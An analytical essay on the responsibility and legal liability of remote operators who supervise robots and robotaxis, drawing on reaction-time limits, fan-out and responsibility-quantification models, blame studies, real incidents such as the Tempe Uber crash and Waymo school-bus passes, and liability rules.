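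An operator who controls the braking herself may also be slow to stop the robot. In *Trajectory Guidance* (2024), a remote operator guided an automated taxi with passengers on board around a construction site. The taxi's own controller braked smoothly when she drew a path for it to follow, but she took much longer to stop it when she drove it directly. The manoeuvre was planned, not an emergency, but the result suggests that a stop button should trigger the robot's own braking rather than require the operator to brake by hand.

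An alert operator cannot help if the machine acts before she can respond. Koopman describes how a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who became trapped underneath it. The car reported the crash to the company's remote centre but tried to pull over without waiting for a reply, dragging the pedestrian along the road.

### Could she have acted earlier?

These calculations measure time from the moment the person enters the robot's path. But a good driver slows down beside a playground before any child runs into the road. The father's lawyer could similarly argue that the operator should have seen an elderly man sitting near the robot's route and paused the robot before he leaned over.

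This is a good argument if something unusual was visible. Perhaps the father had already reached across the table twice, or the robot had been swinging its arm wider than normal all evening. An alert operator could have noticed either over several seconds. She could also catch problems that develop slowly, such as a stack of plates starting to tilt or a robot wandering towards the stairs.

The argument is much weaker if she could see only a man sitting at a table. An operator who stopped the robot every time it passed a seated diner would make the service useless. If the deployer wants robots to wait whenever somebody is within reach, it can program them to do so.

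### What the camera leaves out

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, point out that an operator driving a robot through a camera on its front sees what is ahead, but has to remember or look again for what is to the left, right and behind. Someone in the dining room would know that the father was sitting on the robot's left even while looking at the plates, but an operator who had just switched to that screen might not know he was there.

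The robot's own load can also block the view. A stack of plates held at chest height may hide the part of the room that the arm is about to enter.

A flat picture makes distance harder to judge. The arm and the father's face may overlap on the screen even when they are half a metre apart, or look safely separated when the arm is moving towards the camera. NEO's two cameras and its operators' headsets can restore some sense of depth, but a supervisor watching eight small pictures on a monitor would not have it.

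A remote operator also lacks touch. A waiter who feels a sleeve brush his elbow stops without thinking. Unless the robot measures and transmits the contact, a remote operator has to infer it from the delayed video. Sound can help, because a gasp or the scrape of a chair may come before anything visible. But an operator cannot usefully listen to eight dining rooms at once, and many families would not want her listening to theirs.

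A recording of the incident may be a poor guide to what the operator could have known. An investigator who walks around the room afterwards, or watches footage from another angle, learns things that were never on the operator's screen.

### When stopping is dangerous

The discussion so far has assumed that pressing the stop button makes the robot brake and stand still. Cutting the power and locking the joints may achieve that for an arm bolted to the floor. But a two-legged humanoid needs power to stay upright, because its weight is high above small feet and its motors must constantly correct its balance. If the button cuts the power, its joints go slack and it falls.

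The fall can be worse than the collision. A 30-kilogram robot moving at 1 metre per second has 15 joules of kinetic energy. If it collapses and its centre of mass drops 80 centimetres, the fall releases about 235 joules, nearly sixteen times as much. Not all of that energy would go into a person, and a soft body would absorb some of it, but an operator who cuts the power to protect the father from a moving arm could drop the robot and the plates on him.

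A balancing robot instead needs a controlled stop. It may have to finish a step, put its other foot down or swing an arm back to avoid toppling. The 0.25 metres in the example did not allow for the time and space this takes. The robot can then enter a safe hold, standing still under power while it waits for help. Whether the hold is safe depends on the robot's position, because staying still prolongs the injury if its gripper has closed on somebody's fingers.

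The effectiveness of the operator's stop button depends on how the developer designed the robot to stop. If the operator knows that pressing the button may make the robot fall, she must also decide whether to risk a fall, in the same 0.85 seconds.

### One operator and many robots

Olsen and Goodrich proposed a formula for the number of robots that one person can operate, which they call fan-out:

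fan-out = (IE + NT) / IE

Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention. We can treat interaction effort (IE) here as the time needed to help it. A shop robot that works for 24 minutes and then needs one minute of help takes up 4% of a person's time, so the fan-out is 25.

Helping 20 of these robots one at a time would take 80% of an operator's shift on average, but their needs can overlap. If each robot independently needs help 4% of the time, the chance that none needs it at a given moment is 0.96²⁰, or 44%. The chance that exactly one does is 20 × 0.04 × 0.96¹⁹, or 37%. Two or more therefore need help at once about 19% of the time.

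| Robots per operator | Average number needing help | Chance that two or more need help at once |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.32 | 4% |
| 20 | 0.8 | 19% |
| 25 | 1.0 | 26% |
| 50 | 2.0 | 60% |

The 19% figure is too low for a single operator because it assumes that every robot gets help as soon as it needs it. If she can help only one at a time, the others wait and requests pile up. In a standard queueing model where the robots' working times and the operator's helping times vary randomly, two or more of the 20 robots would be waiting or receiving help about 53% of the time. If helping takes a minute on average, the average wait for help to start would be nearly two minutes.

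Real requests may also come in clusters. Families tend to clear their tables around the same time, and a faulty software update can affect every robot on the same day. Operators who share a pool of requests can cover for each other during random peaks, but this helps less when they are all busy at once.

Fan-out, the number of robots one person can effectively operate at once, falls as operators take on more robots. Olsen and Goodrich divide the interaction effort into choosing which robot to help, understanding its situation, planning what it should do, and expressing the plan as a command. An operator with more robots takes longer to choose among them and has more situations to keep in mind. They suspect that understanding each new situation is the main limit on fan-out, however capable the robots are.

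Software can choose what the operator watches, but it may choose badly. For example, a security system that shows guards whichever camera has detected the most movement keeps showing them trees in a windstorm. Rotating through the cameras gives each an equal share of attention, but a fast intruder can slip past while the guard is watching another camera's feed.

For the dining room, the main weakness of fan-out is that neglect time measures whether a robot is getting its work done rather than whether it is safe. A later version of the formula, in Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out*, likewise uses the time that a robot stays active. A robot might clear tables for an hour without help, giving a high fan-out, yet become dangerous within a second. If the operator must prevent sudden collisions, her safe neglect time is a fraction of a second and her fan-out is close to one.

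An operator who divided her attention equally among eight homes would be looking away from the father's home seven-eighths of the time, when even perfect reactions could not help him.

### Measuring the operator's contribution

Two industrial engineers have tried to turn the idea of limited control into a number. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, ask how much of what a system does depends on the person once we know what the automation did. Their measure is:

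Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Z is the final action, and Y is everything the automation sensed, inferred and selected. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, but an event that happens 99% of the time has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, because the result is nearly certain. H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty about the action that remains once Y is known, which the model attributes to the human. A score of 0 means that the automation fully determined the action, while a score of 1 means that its output had no effect on the action.

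Suppose a robot recommends "go" and "wait" equally often, and the operator makes the final decision. If she overrules one in ten recommendations of each kind, her score is 47%. If she overrules one in a hundred, it is 8%, even though she has the same authority.

Douer and Meyer apply the measure to a weapon system in which a human can authorise or abort every attack. Both the human and the software try to tell targets from non-targets. If they agree on how bad each kind of mistake is and the software is more than twice as sensitive as the human, a rational operator scores below 20%, even though she makes the final decision. She scores low because she mostly follows the software, which is usually right.

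*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) examines an operator at a cheese factory in Israel who receives an alert when a milk tank is empty and presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, one of the 30 tank sensors fails and indicates that a full tank is empty, and the operator ruins the milk if he believes the alert.

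The alerts are correct 99.975% of the time. The operators estimated that they could judge from memory whether a tank was empty with 90% accuracy. Even when an operator suspects that the tank is full, it is empty 99.775% of the time. Flushing a full tank costs 5,040 shekels on average, while climbing up to check an empty one costs 750 in lost production. For a suspicious operator, the expected cost is therefore about 11 shekels for flushing and about 748 for checking. He should always obey the alert, so the sensor fully determines his action and his score is zero.

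Douer and colleagues asked five people how responsible an operator was in different scenarios. In one, the operator flushed a full tank and lost 10,000 shekels' worth of milk. The shift supervisor, the quality manager and the chief financial officer all held him fully responsible, while a control-room operator thought he bore little responsibility. In another, the operator distrusted the alert, checked the tank and found it empty. Three of the five still held him responsible for the delay. Douer and colleagues call these answers anecdotal because the sample was so small.

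The managers had a point in the first scenario, though. The shift supervisor had filled the tank half an hour earlier, and a tank normally lasts four hours, so a phone call to him would probably have revealed the mistake. The operator's colleagues noticed this easy precaution, but the calculation included only the options of flushing the tank or spending 15 minutes checking it.

### How well the experiments support the measure

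Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the model on students who played quality inspectors. The students decided whether a rectangle came from a group of mostly short "intact" items or a group of mostly long "defective" ones, with help from an automatic classifier's red or green signal. The first experiment had 60 participants and the second had 30. In the table, d′ again measures the ability to tell the two groups apart.

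| Experiment | Person's d′ | Classifier's d′ | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | 1.0 | 69% | 77% |
| First | 1.0 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% |
| First | 2.3 | 1.0 | 87% | 85% |
| First | 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% |
| Second, similar priorities | 1.0 | 2.3 | 12% | 43% |
| Second, classifier far keener to flag defects | 1.0 | 2.3 | 73% | 85% |

The predicted and measured averages have a correlation of 0.98, but the values do not always match. In both experiments, when weak judges worked with a strong classifier, they contributed three to four times as much as the model predicted. This made the results worse, because they trusted their own judgment too much. They would have done better to follow the classifier every time.

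The model's error here matters because a person who supervises a very reliable robot is in much the same position. The experiments were also unlike control-room work because participants could look at each rectangle for up to 30 seconds and 40% of the items were defective. The results support the idea that people contribute less as automation improves, but they do not show that the formula can give the right percentage for someone with 0.85 seconds to react.

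### Causal contribution is not duty

The 2018 model does not account for time, so it can give the same score to an operator who must approve each action beforehand and one who can only cancel an action already under way. That difference could determine whether the father is injured.

The score also describes an average over many decisions, not a particular accident. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) therefore proposes two measures for single events. The first estimates how much of the information behind a decision came from the human rather than the system. The second rates how reasonable the human's choice was, given what she knew, by comparing its expected value with that of the best available choice.

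The second measure is incomplete because it covers only whether the operator acted reasonably on what she knew, not whether she ought to have known more. In the dining room case, if she was looking at another home, she had no information about the arm, so not pressing the button was reasonable by this measure. The same would be true if she was looking at her phone.

The original score has a similar limitation. It uses entropy to measure how much a person changes what happens, but not whether she does it well. An operator who presses buttons at random, ignoring the robot's output, scores 100%, and one who never intervenes scores zero whether she had no time to act or didn't bother.

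Douer and Meyer distinguish causal responsibility from "role responsibility", the duties for which someone is accountable, and warn that an operator may have duties without the power to fulfil them. We blame a lifeguard who sleeps while a swimmer drowns, even though he contributed nothing to the events in the water, because he had a duty to intervene and could have done so. The score is most useful for checking whether an operator could have intervened. If even an ideal operator would have had almost no influence over the robot, a deployer should not describe the operator as its safeguard.

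A high score can also indicate a real duty. Koopman describes a Waymo robotaxi that drove through a red light in January 2024 after a remote operator gave it a wrong command. A moped rider who had a green light fell and slid, though nobody reported an injury. If the car relied on the operator for the colour of the light, her answer supplied nearly all the relevant information, and she had good reason to answer carefully.

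The model divides influence between the operator and the robot, and the robot's share includes the effects of everything the developer and deployer chose. A low score for the operator therefore does not make the robot responsible for the rest.

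## Who has been blamed and made to pay

An operator who could have done little to prevent an accident should get little of the blame. Psychologists have tested whether people agree, mostly by describing invented accidents to volunteers and asking them to rate how much each party is to blame. Real accidents are better evidence of who pays and who gets punished, but few are on record, and most of those that involved a remote operator did little harm.

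### When a person and a machine both fail

In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018; journal version 2020), more than 2,500 American volunteers read about cars that killed a pedestrian. Many of the cars had a main driver and a backup driver who was meant to correct the main driver's mistakes. Either driver could be a person or a machine. In some stories the main driver was on a safe course and the backup swerved into the pedestrian. In others the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the backup did nothing. Volunteers rated on a 100-point scale how blameworthy each driver was and how far each had caused the death. Awad and colleagues combined the two ratings because they hardly differed.

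Participants blamed a machine about as much as a person when only one driver had made a mistake, but they blamed the machine less when both had. The table shows average ratings from the first study, which had 786 volunteers, for crashes in which both drivers made mistakes.

| Main driver | Backup driver | Blame on main driver | Blame on backup driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 74 | 74 |
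| Person | Machine | 78 | 53 |
| Machine | Person | 57 | 73 |
| Machine | Machine | 68 | 69 |

A machine driving with a person as backup is the closest of these to remote supervision. The person got 73 points, about the same as someone backing up another person, but the machine's rating was about 10 points lower than that of a machine backed up by another machine. In a second study, where volunteers rated either the car or its manufacturer, the drop was larger, from 76 points for a fully autonomous car to 60 for one with a human backup. A human supervisor may therefore protect a company's reputation even if she never prevents an accident, which is close to what Elish meant by a moral crumple zone.

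Awad and colleagues worry that juries will let manufacturers off too lightly for the same reason. They cite a fatal crash in 2016 in which neither Tesla's Autopilot software nor the driver braked for a lorry. A rumour spread that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film, but there turned out to be no evidence for this.

The difference between people and machines disappeared in a third study, where the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five. People may therefore not favour the machine when the right action is unclear. The stories also do not show how people would judge a backup driver who had no time to react, because volunteers could reasonably assume that a driver whose job was to swerve had time to do so.

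### Do people make allowances for the operator?

In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) tested whether people are more lenient towards a driver who is in no state to take over. Each of 250 licensed drivers read one story about a car that had driven itself without trouble for a long time. The car then met something it could not handle and told its driver, Robyn, to take over immediately. Robyn failed to do so, and the car crashed. In one version, Robyn had been paying full attention. In the others, Robyn had been looking for a podcast, reading the news, or thinking about dinner or a holiday.

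The volunteers understood that a distracted driver is less aware of the road and less able to take over, but they still held Robyn mainly responsible. In the statistical model, the manufacturer's rating was about 56 points below Robyn's on a 100-point scale, and the car's was about 65 points below. Robyn's perceived ability to avoid the crash had no significant effect on the ratings.

It also made no significant difference whether Robyn had chosen to do something else or had drifted off. If the same holds in control rooms, people may judge an operator whose attention fails after forty uneventful minutes much as they would one who was watching television.

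But people might blame an operator less than they blamed Robyn. Some volunteers argued that Robyn had chosen to buy or use such a car and had accepted the duty to supervise it. An operator also accepts her job, but the deployer decides how many robots she has to watch. The few volunteers who mentioned human limits, such as slow reactions, held the driver less responsible. Beckers and colleagues had not told them about the research on vigilance, which a lawyer defending an operator would certainly want to present, and it is an open question whether it would have changed their minds.

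The paper's full title describes these crashes as ones that drivers "cannot reasonably avoid", but the volunteers had to infer that from the distraction and the sudden request in the stories. Some may have thought that a driver who tried hard enough would have avoided the crash.

### Approving a decision and failing to notice one

*In the loop, out of sync*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, reports that volunteers barely distinguished between approving a machine's bad decision, as a remote assistant might, and failing to stop it, as a supervisor might. In the first experiment, 260 people read about a hospital where AI software wrongly gave a patient low priority, and the patient died. A nurse either had to authorise the software's decisions, could intervene when necessary, or had no control once it was running. People held the nurse about equally responsible for authorising the decision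 and for failing to intervene, but far less responsible, by at least 1.39 standard deviations, when the nurse had no control.

The second experiment, with 520 people, also varied whether the software was under what some philosophers call meaningful human control. Software meets this standard when it responds to the reasons that the people responsible consider important, and when somebody understands its limits. When the hospital had not met these conditions, volunteers blamed its IT staff and its board more, but did not blame the nurse less. If people treat robots the same way, proof that a deployer gave one operator too many homes to supervise could damage the deployer without helping the operator.

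By contrast, the 164 volunteers in one experiment usually blamed an autonomous robot for a workplace accident, rather than the person who was only monitoring it. If the person was operating the robot, they usually blamed her. The World Economic Forum's *We blame robots for work accidents when they're autonomous* reports the experiment, in which researchers including the psychologist Doug Gillan described accidents to the volunteers.

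The two results may conflict partly because the nurse could intervene, and volunteers may have assumed that intervening was part of the job. "Monitoring" can mean just watching. If so, an operator's job description could affect how much people blame her, even when the work is the same.

Some other findings look contradictory but come from studies of different questions. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, 198 people blamed machine drivers more than human drivers for crashes, but each story had only one driver, so participants could not divide the blame between a human and a machine. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* cites conflicting research, including a study in which people judged a crash more harshly when automation had caused it and thought the victims deserved more compensation. Yet *Blame of crash causation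 across varying levels of vehicle automation* (2019) reports that 37.4% of students blamed the driver of a fully automated car.

People do not always blame the human less as the robot makes more of the decisions. *Autonomous surgical robotic systems and the liability dilemma* reports a survey about patients harmed in robotic surgery. When the surgeon made the decisions, 49% of answers named the surgeon as responsible. When the robot carried out the surgeon's plan and malfunctioned, only a minority named the surgeon, and 63% named the manufacturer. But when the robot made most or all of the decisions, the surgeon was again the most common answer, at about 40%, ahead of the manufacturer at 25% and the hospital at 21%. The malfunction probably explains why so many people named the manufacturer in the second case. When the machine has no obvious fault, many people seem to blame the nearest professional.

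### What operators think of their own responsibility

People who do this kind of work may also blame themselves or their colleagues. In *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*, Yamazoe and Yamaguchi (2026) asked 34 staff at a fire station in Himeji, Japan, to imagine a self-driving ambulance whose crew did not have to touch the steering wheel or pedals and might be busy treating a patient. If it crashed on an ordinary journey, 21 would hold the crew on board mainly responsible, 8 the driving system or its manufacturer, and 5 the fire department. The answers for emergency journeys were similar, with 19 choosing the crew.

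Eighteen of the staff chose the crew for both kinds of journey and, on average, gave it about 85% of the responsibility. One person wrote that they would not use automated driving at all if the driver could be responsible for a crash during it. The survey is far too small to represent all firefighters, and its answers may reflect professional pride as much as views about fault. Still, it suggests that operators may not blame the software in their defense, even when they have a good case.

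*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing remote operators. Its 274 participants watched videos from a simulated delivery drone. An alarm sounded when the drone got into trouble, and ten seconds later the participant had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. The screen showed six actions, but software controlled whether six, four, two or one of them were available. The available actions always included the right one until the tenth and last flight, when the drone crashed whatever the participant chose.

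Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than the others, but those with two felt no less responsible than those with six. Participants answered the questionnaire right after a crash that nobody could have prevented, so having a few useless options may be enough to make an operator feel responsible. This is relevant to the dining-room operator, whose button might not have worked in time.

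But Faas and colleagues asked participants to judge themselves, and none of the studies described here asked outsiders to judge someone supervising a robot from another building. The surgical survey included a surgeon who used a tele-robotic system, and *Low-rank human-like agents* describes an experiment about a military drone pilot deciding whether to launch a strike. The surgeon and the pilot both made the important decisions themselves. Any prediction of how the public would judge a supervisor in Manila who failed to press a button is therefore a guess based on studies of drivers, nurses and surgeons.

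### Where a machine's share of the blame goes

A court cannot order a robot to pay damages, so if jurors think the robot is partly to blame, its share has to go to somebody else. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 199 American mock jurors. Each read two stories about harm from generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice. The jurors divided the fault among the victim, the company deploying the AI, the person using it and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without it.

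About 36% of the jurors had put some of the blame on the AI. In 27% to 73% of the answers that did so, depending on which of several reasonable calculations is used, some of this blame later moved to the user or the victim rather than the deployer. The stories had no operator employed by the deployer. In the dining-room case, a juror who first blamed the robot might shift that blame to the operator, or to the father for leaning across the table.

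However, Nguyen and colleagues cite research by Hans, who found that jurors held corporations to a higher standard of conduct than individuals. They also cite a study by Lima and colleagues in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines but expected developers to pay more. This suggests that people can blame the operator and still want the company to pay.

### The Predator crash at Nogales

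At about 3:50 am on 25 April 2006, an unmanned Predator B aircraft crashed northwest of Nogales, Arizona, while patrolling the border for US Customs and Border Protection. Nobody on the ground was hurt. The pilot was at a ground control station with two nearly identical consoles, one normally used for flying and the other for operating the camera. Each had a control that could stop the engine.

The console controlling the aircraft locked up, and the pilot switched to the other one without following the checklist. Switching consoles closed the aircraft's fuel valve, and the engine lost power. The aircraft began its automatic procedure for lost contact with the ground, but it could not stay in the air without an engine.

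FlightGlobal, citing preliminary information from investigators, opened its report by attributing the crash to "operator error", which was true but incomplete. The following year, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, listed the pilot's failure to use the checklist first in its statement of probable cause, but also included the absence of a flight instructor from the control station (*Public Meeting of October 16, 2007*, 2007).

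The pilot had more than 3,500 flight hours, but only 27 in this type of aircraft. AVweb's *NTSB Cites Range Of Safety Issues In UAV Investigation* adds that he was not proficient in emergency procedures. The agency had let him fly on condition that an instructor was in the control station, but Aviation Accident Summaries records that the instructor was in another building and came in only after the station had been shut down. It also notes that the agency provided very little oversight of the programme.

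The consoles had locked up repeatedly before, and nobody had fixed the problem. According to Aviation Safety Network, technicians had got the system working before the flight without replacing a card in the console used to fly the aircraft. The NTSB listed the lockups, the manufacturer's poor maintenance procedures and the agency's weak supervision as contributing factors, and issued 22 safety recommendations.

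The cost of the damaged aircraft fell first on the government, which owned it. The NTSB determines causes and does not punish anyone, and its findings do not show what happened to the pilot's career. The remote pilot made a mistake, and the investigation also looked beyond him. But he was flying the aircraft himself, so the Nogales case is limited evidence of how investigators would treat someone who was only watching.

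### The Uber test driver in Tempe

Rafaela Vasquez was not a remote operator, since she was sitting in the car, but her job was to watch software drive and step in when it failed. On the night of 18 March 2018, the Uber test car she was supervising hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing how it classified her and did not predict her path correctly.

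The NTSB concluded in 2019 that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor assessment of safety risks, weak oversight of its drivers and failure to deal with their automation complacency. Uber had earlier cut the staff in each test car from two people to one, and it rarely checked the recordings from its driver-facing cameras. The NTSB also criticised Arizona's oversight of testing and cited Herzberg's decision to cross the road outside a crosswalk.

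Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks, for an undisclosed sum. In 2019 prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the next year. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a less serious offence, and received three years of supervised probation.

Uber paid and its driver, Vasquez, got the criminal record, as the moral crumple zone argument would predict. But Vasquez does not fit the definition of a liability sink very well, because she was watching one car, had a brake pedal and no network delay, and probably had enough time. The stronger complaint is that nobody prosecuted Uber's managers, who also had plenty of control over the risk. Her case would be a poor precedent for prosecuting a remote operator who was looking at one of seven other screens at the time.

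### Waymo's remote agents

Waymo blamed a remote operator's command when one of its cars ran a red light in January 2024. The account Koopman quotes does not name the operator or mention any payment or penalty. A moped rider fell, but the car did not touch the rider and nobody reported an injury, so there may have been little basis for a lawsuit.

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin, Texas. The NTSB reports that the car first stopped and sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle then passed the bus. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none crashed.

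The agent's wrong answer cannot explain Waymo's wider problem with school buses. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that by the time Waymo recalled its software in December 2025, Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year. The incidents continued after the recall. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* describes one on 25 March 2026, when children were boarding. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reports that on 6 November the federal vehicle safety regulator opened a new investigation, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether Waymo's software fix had worked.

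Some coverage nevertheless emphasized human error. The trade magazine School Bus Fleet published *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) on 5 March, when the NTSB was still early in its investigation. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. The headline describes one incident fairly, but a reader could easily think it explains all of them. It also leaves out the possibility that the fault lay partly in how Waymo set up the question: what the agent could see, how long she had, and why the car would accept a "No" about a bus it had already stopped for.

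School districts in Austin and Atlanta told Education Week (2026) that they had reported Waymo's violations to the police, who issued citations to the company. Any fine went to Waymo. If the company followed its own policy, the agent lost her certification at least until she had retrained.

People do not always look for a remote operator to blame. When a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, the NTSB mentioned a remote agent only for calling the emergency services after the collision and later directing the car to the kerb.

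### Tesla's remote collisions

Tesla's remote operators can steer its cars, so their mistakes are easier to connect to a collision. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, describes a crash report that Tesla filed with the federal regulator about a Model Y in Houston. The car had stopped on a dead-end residential road. An operator took control, drove it onto a grassy slope and hit a tree stump at 2 mph.

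Walford reports that this was the first time Tesla had listed the driver in such a filing as "Remote". Two earlier incidents, in July 2025 and January 2026, had also involved remote intervention. The new label makes these crashes easier to find. It also slightly supports the driver view, because Tesla itself used the driver category for a person who was somewhere else. The label does not indicate whether the operator was careless or the cameras failed to show the stump. Walford does not mention discipline or payment, and at 2 mph the most expensive damage was probably to Tesla's own car.

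### Why the public record may mislead

None of the remote operators in these cases killed or seriously injured anyone. A prosecutor has no reason to charge someone over a tree stump, and a victim with no injury has little to claim. The lack of a reported conviction is therefore weak evidence that a remote operator would avoid one after a death. The only fatal case, in Tempe, ended with the conviction of an operator who was sitting in the car.

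Settlements hide cases that did cause harm from public view. When a company settles with a family quickly and confidentially, no court decides whether the operator was careless or whether the deployer gave her too much to watch. Insurance has a similar effect. Koopman points out that a ride-hailing company whose drivers use their own cars has a strong incentive to make sure the drivers are very well insured, because a dispute will then seldom reach court and involve the company. A deployer that gets its operators from an outside vendor has the same incentive.

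An operator can also lose her job without any public record of it. If a vendor in Manila dismisses someone after an accident in Tokyo or Phoenix, reporters in those cities may never hear about it. A vendor that has to cover the deployer's costs might also cut bonuses or staff, in which case operators would lose income because of the accident without any judgment against them.

Companies mostly keep this information private, as Markey found when he asked about crashes. School Bus Fleet reported that his inquiry had raised new concerns about how companies use remote operators, but the inquiry did not produce a list of accidents or of people who had lost their jobs.

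The hidden cases could include operators whom companies dismissed unfairly, which would support the liability-sink view, but they could also include many accidents after which the company paid, fixed the software and blamed nobody. A journalist is more likely to hear about a worker with a grievance than about one whose employer treated her well. Finding out which outcome is more common would require a sample of accidents selected before anyone knew who got the blame, with a record of what happened to each operator.

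Injuries involving humanoid robots are likely to leave even less public evidence. None of the cases above involved a humanoid. Household models are only just reaching customers, so their operators have had little opportunity to injure anyone, and courts have had even less opportunity to decide a claim. Robotaxi companies have to report crashes to a federal regulator, and strangers film their cars on the street. If a humanoid hits someone at home, the only people who know what happened may be the family, the operator and the company that holds the recording.

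## Which liability rules protect victims without overburdening operators

A liability rule determines who pays for an accident, and so who has a reason to spend money to prevent the next one. We can judge rules for remote operation by whether the injured person gets paid, whether the people who could prevent harm have a reason to do so, and how much the operator has to bear. A rule can do well on one test and badly on another. If the dining-room operator had to pay the father's medical bills herself, she would have a reason to be careful, but he would receive very little and nobody would redesign the arm.

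### A $100,000 injury

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a household robot has a 1% chance each year of injuring somebody, and that an injury causes $100,000 of harm. The expected harm is $1,000 a year. The operator can lower the risk to 0.9% by making an extra effort. The company could instead spend $400 a year on an automatic stop, which halts the arm when somebody comes close and lowers the risk to 0.3%.

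The operator's effort prevents $100 of expected harm a year. The stop prevents $700 of expected harm and costs $400, so somebody should fit it. The table shows how much each precaution would save the party that pays for injuries if the operator has $5,000 to lose.

| Who pays for every injury | What the victim receives | Payer's yearly saving from operator effort | Payer's yearly saving from the stop |
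|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | $5,000 | $5 | $35 |
| Company | $100,000 | $100 | $700 |

The operator cannot install a safety stop on the robot. The company can, but it has no financial reason to if it pays nothing for injuries. If it must pay for every injury, it will install the stop. It will also have a reason to give the operator breaks and fewer screens, because her effort reduces the number of injuries it pays for.

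The $5 figure assumes that the operator pays whether or not she was careful. Under a negligence rule that courts applied perfectly, a careful operator would pay nothing, so her effort would save her the whole expected payment of $50 a year. That is a stronger incentive, but still only half of what her effort is worth to the people in the house. If the tiredness were as bad for her as losing $70, she would be better off being careless. The threat of dismissal may matter more to her than either figure, but dismissing her would not compensate the father.

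### Claims that begin with the operator's mistake

Vicarious liability lets the father collect from the operator's employer, but only if he proves that the operator was careless. If courts find carelessness in half of all accidents, the $400 stop would save the employer only $350 a year in damages. The stop is worth buying only if the employer expects to pay for at least 57% of injuries.

A second gap arises when a contractor employs the operator, because the contractor may have neither the money nor the insurance to pay victims. Koopman recommends holding companies accountable for unsafe remote operation even if they use contractors to set up "corporate liability firewalls." Britain's Department for Transport applies a similar principle to regulation in *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, a December 2025 call for evidence. A company licensed to run driverless vehicles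 may contract out remote operations but keeps ultimate legal and regulatory responsibility for overseeing journeys.

An employer that has paid the victim may also try to recover the money from the employee. In the leading English case, *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), a lorry driver reversed into his own father, who worked for the same company. The employer's insurer paid the father, then sued the son in the employer's name to recover the money, and the House of Lords allowed the claim. British insurers later agreed not to bring such claims except in cases of collusion or wilful misconduct. That agreement is not law, and it would not bind a vendor in another country.

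German employment law limits how much an employer can recover from an employee according to her degree of fault. She owes nothing for slight negligence. For ordinary negligence, the court divides the loss between them based on factors such as whether the employer could have insured against it, her pay and the danger of the work. For gross negligence she usually owes the full amount, although courts can reduce it if it is far out of proportion to her wages. She owes everything if she caused the harm intentionally. If the victim sues her directly, she can require her employer to cover its share, but this is little help if the employer is insolvent.

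On this scale, an operator who missed the arm because she was checking another home would probably owe nothing, while one who had muted an alarm to avoid being disturbed might owe a great deal. Other countries could adopt a similar limit without harming victims, because it affects only how the employer and employee divide the loss after the victim has been compensated. But the German rule generally protects employees, so a vendor could remove this protection by using genuinely self-employed operators.

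### Product claims under the new European directive

A victim who brings a product liability claim doesn't have to prove that the operator was careless, but does have to prove that the product was defective. The European Union rewrote its product liability rules in 2024, partly to make defects easier to prove. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the new directive into national law, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. The old rules will still apply to a robot sold before then, even if it injures somebody in 2028.

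The directive treats software as a product, and a manufacturer remains liable for defects caused by updates it controls. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses. It must also presume a defect if the product failed a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may have to show only that a defect was likely. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative.

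These changes would help a father in Berlin or Lyon, particularly if the company had the only recording of the accident. But they may not cover the staffing of the control room. Under the directive, a digital service that a product needs to work, such as traffic data for a navigation system, can count as one of the product's components. It is unclear whether this includes a person watching a robot's camera feed. If it does, a robot could be defective because its operator has too many homes to watch. Otherwise, the father needs one claim about the robot's arm and another about the staffing.

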